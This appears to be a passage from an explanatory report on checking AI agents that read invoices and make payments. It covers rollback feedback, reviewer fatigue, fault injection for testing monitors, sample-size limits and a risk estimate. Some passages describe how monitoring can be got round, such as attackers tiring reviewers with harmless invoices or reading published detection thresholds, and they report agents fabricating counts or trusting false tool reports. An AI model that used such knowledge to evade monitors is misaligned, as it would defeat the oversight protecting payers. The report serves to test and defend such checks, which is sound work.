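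Dubey tested repair on the agents that look up amounts and report a total. When a recalculated total or a coverage check raised an alarm, the program returned the agent to its last fact-gathering step and let it continue from there. Dubey tried several kinds of feedback on the same 55 failed runs, repeating each three times:

| What the program added after the rollback | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
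| Nothing, just a fresh try | 16% |
| An instruction to check again | 36% |
| The name of the failed check, without values | 45% |
| The finding, with values | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

Across all 120 runs, naming the failed check raised the share of successful tasks from 52% to 73% and used about one extra model call per run. It spoiled no correct runs, because the checks had raised no false alarms. It was the only kind of feedback whose advantage over a fresh try remained significant after Dubey corrected for multiple comparisons. The experiment doesn't establish that naming the check is better than a plain instruction to check again, because Dubey compared each kind of feedback only with a fresh try.

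Agents recovered no more often when the message included values than when it said only which check had failed, even though the message with values contained the correct total in 26 of the 55 cases. The company can therefore leave values out of its feedback, which also prevents the agent from copying a number from it without finding the mistake.

Feedback was less useful in a study of formal proofs. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, gave two models four tries at difficult theorems that they had already failed to prove. All the conditions below included an instruction to produce a correct proof:

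| What else the model saw | Qwen3.6-27B, solved out of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, solved out of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | 34 |
| The error message | 41 | 30 |
| Its failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Its failed proof and the error message | 40 | 12 |

When shown their own failed proofs, Qwen copied them in 17% of attempts and DeepSeek in 61%. Dubey's rollback avoids this by removing the failed answer from the conversation. Copying doesn't explain why an error message alone failed to help with proofs. A likely reason is that an agent can easily fix a missed lookup once it knows to look for one, whereas a hard proof is still hard to write after the model sees the error message.

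Some faults come back after any rollback. In 25 live runs with deliberate faults, a retry fixed four out of five abrupt changes of goal and none of the other faults. When a tool was broken, the agent got the same bad result again, and the alarm helped mainly by ending the run sooner. Looping agents stopped after 10 steps instead of 30. Wang and colleagues' failed runs showed that the fault is often in the plan, which doesn't change when the agent returns to the previous step. Rolling back an agent's conversation also doesn't recover money the agent has already sent.

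Frequent checks leave an agent with less work to redo after a failure, but each check also takes work. Suppose a check takes as much work as $c$ steps, each step goes wrong with a small probability $p$, and a failed check means redoing everything since the previous check. The interval that minimizes total work is then about $\sqrt{c/p}$ steps. With $c = 4$ and $p = 1\%$, that is about 20 steps. Zhao and colleagues derive an exact formula for the best interval, and its predictions matched the best observed interval at every value of $c$ they tested with GPT-6 Astra.

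### Human attention runs out

A person can settle cases that no program can, but reviewing the alarms in the payment example already takes 24 hours of clerk time a day. Adding clerks would help with the workload but would not necessarily make them more attentive.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent that asked permission before running commands. One prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

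Anthropic was arguing for making the classifier the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people protecting their own files may do better. The decline during sessions should still concern any company that relies on approvals. The kind of question also seems to matter, since Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. This can make sense even if users are worse than the classifier at detecting danger on average, because someone who has seen few prompts may read the next one more carefully.

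Evidence from ordinary work is harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments per review fell by 22%. Reviewers may have become careless, or the agents' code may have improved, which would justify both changes. Yu and colleagues favour the first explanation but did not measure code quality directly.

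If attention does decline with use, sending more cases to a person can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer saw all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64% of actions. Because the simulation assumes this fatigue, it shows that the effect is possible but not how large it is in practice. An attacker could exploit this by sending dozens of slightly odd but harmless invoices before the fraudulent one.

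Clerks also need to see what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found problems with user review in 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80, the user had let actions through without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. It concludes that frequent, uninformative prompts lead people to allow everything. "Approve payment?" is uninformative. A better prompt shows the invoice next to the order and states that the account number is new.

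*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that people who only supervise a task gradually lose the skills they need to judge it. It recommends rotating reviewers and giving them regular practice at the work itself. The company can provide some of this practice by having clerks type in the total from the page before they see the model's figure, which also gives the program an independent reading.

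The payment program should also check a total typed by a clerk against the same relations as a total read by the model. İşcan's gate could prompt a user for one missing fact and then treated the answer as true. When İşcan deliberately supplied wrong answers, the gate released a wrong plan in 169 of 431 cases. It could reject a wrong answer only if the written requirements also constrained that fact, and it even released some plans that used a signal the requirements explicitly excluded.

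## Testing the check and estimating the remaining risk

A wrong payment that every check misses looks like a correct one in the company's records, so the company can't use its records to count the errors that get through. Engineers deal with this by inserting known faults at known times, a method called fault injection. They then measure what share of the faults the check detects, how long detection takes, and how often the check raises an alarm when nothing is wrong.

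### Inserting known faults

The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, recommends fault injection when engineers integrate and test a system. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (Abboush, Hatahet and Rausch, 2025) describes the procedure for a car's control unit connected to a simulated vehicle. The tester first records a "golden run" without faults, then chooses a fault's type, place and time, repeats the drive and compares the two runs. If $h(t)$ is the healthy signal, an offset fault replaces it with $h(t) + b$, a gain fault with $g \cdot h(t)$ and a delay with $h(t - \tau)$. On an invoice, a total in cents instead of euros resembles a gain fault, and figures from the previous invoice resemble a delay.

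For the payment system, a set of invoices that a clerk has already read can serve as the golden run. The company can insert faults in three places:

- In the document, for example by smudging a digit or adding a second invoice to the file. This tests the model and the checks together.
- In the model's output, by changing 1,200 to 12,000 after the model has read it. This tests only the checks, but it is cheap.
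- In a tool or record, for example by making the database return the wrong order.

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) gives the usual reasons for inserting errors instead of waiting for natural ones, which are infrequent, unpredictable and costly to label. The check must not have access to the list of inserted faults. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) keeps that list in a separate record, outside the trace that the detector reads. The company also needs a test copy of its system that cannot send money out.

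An agent may rely on a tool's false report because it hasn't seen the contradicting evidence, rather than because it ignored it. In *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), agents tried to change an airline reservation with a tool that reported success but changed nothing. The agent relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. It had seen the unchanged reservation beforehand in only 17 of those runs, saw it afterwards in 27, and never saw it in 57. Removing a cue to read the reservation again raised the number of runs that relied on the false report from 76 to all 115. The payment program should therefore confirm that a payment was cancelled, rather than leave that step to the agent.

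### A draft procedure for monitoring software

Gaikwad's two drafts from August 2026 apply fault injection to software that monitors a language model service. The monitor is under test, and the model is part of the test environment. As before, a fault is a shift in a measure of behaviour, and its cause doesn't matter. The Gaikwad terminology draft lists shifts in refusals, in answers that the supplied context doesn't support, and in policy violations that reach users, plus any of these confined to one model version. The procedure produces five measures:

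| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Detection latency | Time from the start of a fault to the alarm |
| Detection coverage | Share of inserted faults, of a stated size, that raise an alarm |
| Detection threshold magnitude | Smallest shift that the monitor detects at a chosen coverage |
| False detection rate | Alarms while no fault is present, over a stated period |
| Boundary masking | Share of the shift that other software, such as an output filter, removes before the monitor can observe it |

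Several of the rules would improve most tests of this kind. Testers must freeze the monitor's settings and define what counts as an alarm before the first trial. They must run at least 20 trials for each combination of fault, size, time profile and load, with a quiet period after each trial. They must report latency together with the number of undetected faults, because a monitor that detects only one fault in ten may detect that one very quickly. A full series is slow because if a monitor averages over a five-minute window, each trial must allow at least 100 minutes for an alarm, and 20 trials with undetected faults take more than 33 hours.

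The drafts set no passing score, so a monitor can complete the procedure and still be useless. They also don't require inserted faults to resemble natural ones. Results are comparable only within one environment. Because the faults are shifts in rates, the procedure suits the company's count of failed checks per batch but not its check on a single invoice.

The measurements also end at the alarm. A third draft, *Terminology for Reporting Output Behavior Incidents in Large Language Model Services* (Gaikwad, 2026), distinguishes detection from notification, which occurs when the information reaches someone responsible. An alarm in a channel that nobody reads counts as detection without notification. For payments, the company should measure the time until the program holds the money.

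These drafts are one person's work, not a standard. They expire in February 2027 and, by their own terms, may be cited only as work in progress. In August 2026, the IETF's *Benchmarking Methodology (bmwg)* page listed three other drafts by Gaikwad as related documents, but the group had not adopted either of the fault detection drafts.

### Why inserted faults can flatter a check

In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) divide the errors in hallucination tests into natural, semi-natural and synthetic ones. Semi-natural errors are real model errors that researchers made more likely, for example by withholding the document needed for an answer. They warn that good results on synthetic errors do not necessarily transfer to natural ones.

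Dubey's monitor caught at least about half of the loops inserted into agent runs. Dubey then collected 30 runs at a high temperature without inserting any faults, and 11 of them failed. Seven of the failures were silent stops, which a simple completion check caught. Three others contained fabricated counts, and the monitor caught one of these. Its AUROC on the 30 runs was between 0.31 and 0.42, where guessing gives 0.5. With only 11 failures, chance could easily move that score by 0.1, so the monitor may be no worse than guessing, but these runs give no evidence that it works. Even a version calibrated at the same temperature raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs.

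For a follow-up study, Dubey fixed the design before collecting data and required at least ten hallucinations. The 55 planned runs produced only two hallucinations, so Dubey made no claim about detection. Across all 175 runs without inserted faults, there were nine hallucinations, and the agent invented an input in only two of them. At that rate, it would take about 875 runs to get ten invented inputs.

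Studies of other checks had similar results. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of citation checkers, GPT-5.1 caught 85% of the false citations made by altering entries, but only 66% of those written by a language model. *HalluGen* (2025) tested a detector for false details in restored images. Its AUROC was 0.91 for inserted errors that contradicted the original measurement, 0.77 for inserted errors consistent with it, and 0.73 for real errors. Images differ greatly from invoices, but the detector's score on consistent errors was clearly closer to its score on real ones. The company should therefore insert errors that keep net + tax equal to the total, as well as single wrong digits.

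The mix of inserted errors can determine the measured detection rate. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) inserted 6,947 single errors of eleven types and detected between 0% and 100% of them, depending on the type. Suppose the company inserts 90 misread totals and 10 wrong pages whose order numbers match. Its relations catch all the misread totals but none of the wrong pages, so it reports 90% detection. If the model's real errors are split evenly between these two types, the true detection rate is 50%.

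How faults are produced also affects the mix of failures they cause. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) found that in the cloud software OpenStack, faults written by language models caused more visible crashes, while those from a rule-based tool caused more silent failures. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) sensibly tests wrong but plausible tool outputs separately from timeouts, malformed replies and other detectable faults.

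Natural errors can also occur together. *OptArgus* (2026) supplements its inserted errors with 6,292 naturally produced outputs and notes that one output may contain several interacting errors. On an invoice, such errors can cancel each other out.

Inserted faults can also make a check look worse than it is. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) planted 150 errors in documents and counted every other finding as a false positive, even if it was a real error that was already there. Someone should review such findings before counting them as false positives.

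The best supplement is an audit of outputs from normal use. A clerk reads a random sample of invoices, including ones that raised no alarm, without seeing the model's figures. Whenever the company changes a check, it can then rerun it on every error the clerk found.

### What small samples allow

The formula for the number of calibration examples also works in reverse. If a check raises no false alarms in $n$ independent clean runs, the highest true rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence is

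$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The same formula gives a lower limit on detection when a check catches every inserted fault. Applied to results from earlier sections, it gives:

| Result | Limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Recalculated totals: no false alarms in 63 runs | False alarm rate up to 4.6% |
| Form of tool results: no false alarms in 1,825 runs | False alarm rate up to 0.16% |
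| Vibration test records: 16 of 16 inserted errors stopped | Detection at least 83% |
| Gaikwad's minimum of 20 trials, if all succeed | Detection at least 86% |
| Totals and coverage on Llama: 110 of 110 failures caught | Detection at least 97% |

The company needs 2,995 clean runs with no false alarms to support a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. If one false alarm occurs, it needs about 4,740 clean runs, and if two occur, about 6,300.

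These limits assume independent runs that resemble real use. If 2,995 invoices come from 60 suppliers with fixed layouts, and false alarms depend on the layout, the sample gives little more information than 60 independent examples. The upper limit on the false alarm rate would then be 4.9%.

Measuring a miss rate takes even more data because only wrong readings count. If the model misreads 1% of invoices, a clerk has to read about 3,000 to find 30 errors. Even if the check stopped all 30, its true miss rate could be 9.5%. If the model misreads only 0.1%, the clerk has to read about 30,000 invoices to find 30 errors. The clerk could save time by reading only invoices on which two models disagree, but that would leave out the errors the models share.

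### An estimate for the invoice agent

The company can now combine the parts. Let $e$ be the share of invoices with a wrong reading that would cause a wrong payment. Of these errors, a share $c$ is covered by some relation. Of the covered errors, a share $s$ also affects the record used for comparison, which leaves every residual at zero. Of the rest, a share $m$ stays within the tolerance, and of those that raise an alarm, a clerk approves a share $u$ anyway. The share of invoices that end in a wrong payment is

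$$R = e\,\bigl[1 - c(1-s)(1-m)(1-u)\bigr].$$

With invented but plausible values, 10,000 invoices give:

| Assumption | Value | Wrong payments |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices with a wrong reading ($e$) | 1%, or 100 invoices | |
| No relation covers the error, for example because a new supplier has no account on file ($1-c$) | 5% of the 100 | 5.0 |
| The comparison record has the same error, for example because the order number came from the same wrong page ($s$) | 5% of the remaining 95 | 4.8 |
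| The residual is within the tolerance ($m$) | 2% of the remaining 90 | 1.8 |
| A clerk approves the payment after an alarm ($u$) | 10% of the remaining 88 | 8.8 |
| Total | | 20.4 |

The checks and clerks together reduce wrong payments from 1% of invoices to 0.2%. A test that inserted errors only into covered readings with a correct record for comparison would show a 98% detection rate. That rate would be accurate for those readings, but a fifth of all the model's errors would still lead to wrong payments.

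Each share applies only to errors that reached that stage, so multiplying the shares doesn't require independence. The calculation assumes that the company measured each share on natural errors and that the mix of invoices stays the same. It also assumes that clerks properly correct any payment they don't approve, and that false alarms never lead them to make a correct payment wrong.

The result is proportional to $e$, so halving the model's error rate halves the risk if nothing else changes. Of the other four values, $s$ and $u$ have the widest plausible ranges. Varying them gives these numbers of wrong payments per 10,000 invoices:

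| Errors shared with the comparison record | Clerks approve 2% | Clerks approve 10% | Clerks approve 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 17 | 54 |
| 5% | 13 | 20 | 56 |
| 30% | 36 | 41 | 67 |

A more independent record makes the largest difference when clerks are attentive, but it hardly helps when they are inattentive, because they still pay half of the detected errors. The 50% column is plausible, given that most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, though a clerk who sees the invoice beside the order should do better.

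The values also affect one another. If the company removed the tolerance, $m$ would fall from 2% to zero, but partial deliveries would cause more false alarms. If the extra alarms made clerks less careful, so that they approved 12% of bad payments instead of 10%, the total would rise from 20.4 to 20.6.

Some errors cost much more than others, which a count of wrong payments doesn't show. The 1.8 errors within the tolerance of 100 used earlier cost at most 120 each, or about 220 in total. If each of the 4.8 shared errors doubles a payment of 1,200, they cost about 5,700. The company should repeat the calculation with amounts of money before deciding what to improve.

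The estimate leaves out attacks because they have no stable rate, since a fraudster chooses which errors to send. The company should state separately how many sources an attacker would have to control (the security index) and how much one successful fraud could cost. It should also be careful about publishing its test results. As Gaikwad points out, a published detection threshold shows how large a fault can be without being noticed, and a published false alarm rate helps an attacker work out how much noise would exhaust the people who respond to alarms.

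### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer who hears that a system "checks all outputs" can ask:

1. Which outputs have a true value, and what does the check compare each one with?
2. Who or what can change both the output and the thing it is compared with?
3. Which wrong outputs would leave every residual at zero, and did the testers insert any of those?
4. How many natural errors did the test include, and how did the testers find the ones that raised no alarm?
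5. What are the false alarm and miss rates per task, and how many independent cases support them?
6. How often are all the sources wrong together, with the same wrong answer?
7. What happens after an alarm, and how often does a bad output go through anyway?
8. Which of these figures did someone measure on the current model, and which did they assume?

The share of errors a check catches can change with every model update. In *AndroidFlux* (2026), the same procedure for finding errors made by phone-operating agents caught 70% of one model's errors but only 38% of another's, and weaker models tended to make more obvious mistakes. Suppose a new invoice model halves the error rate from 1% to 0.5%, but the check catches only 38% of its errors instead of 70%. The share of invoices with undetected errors then stays about the same, going from 0.30% to 0.31%.

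After changing models, the company has to remeasure the error rate, the mix of errors and the share of errors the model has in common with other sources. It also has to recalibrate any learned score, since thresholds rarely transfer. Tests that insert errors into the model's output remain valid as long as the output format and the checking program stay the same. The arithmetic relations don't need recalibration, because a correctly read invoice satisfies them whichever model read it.
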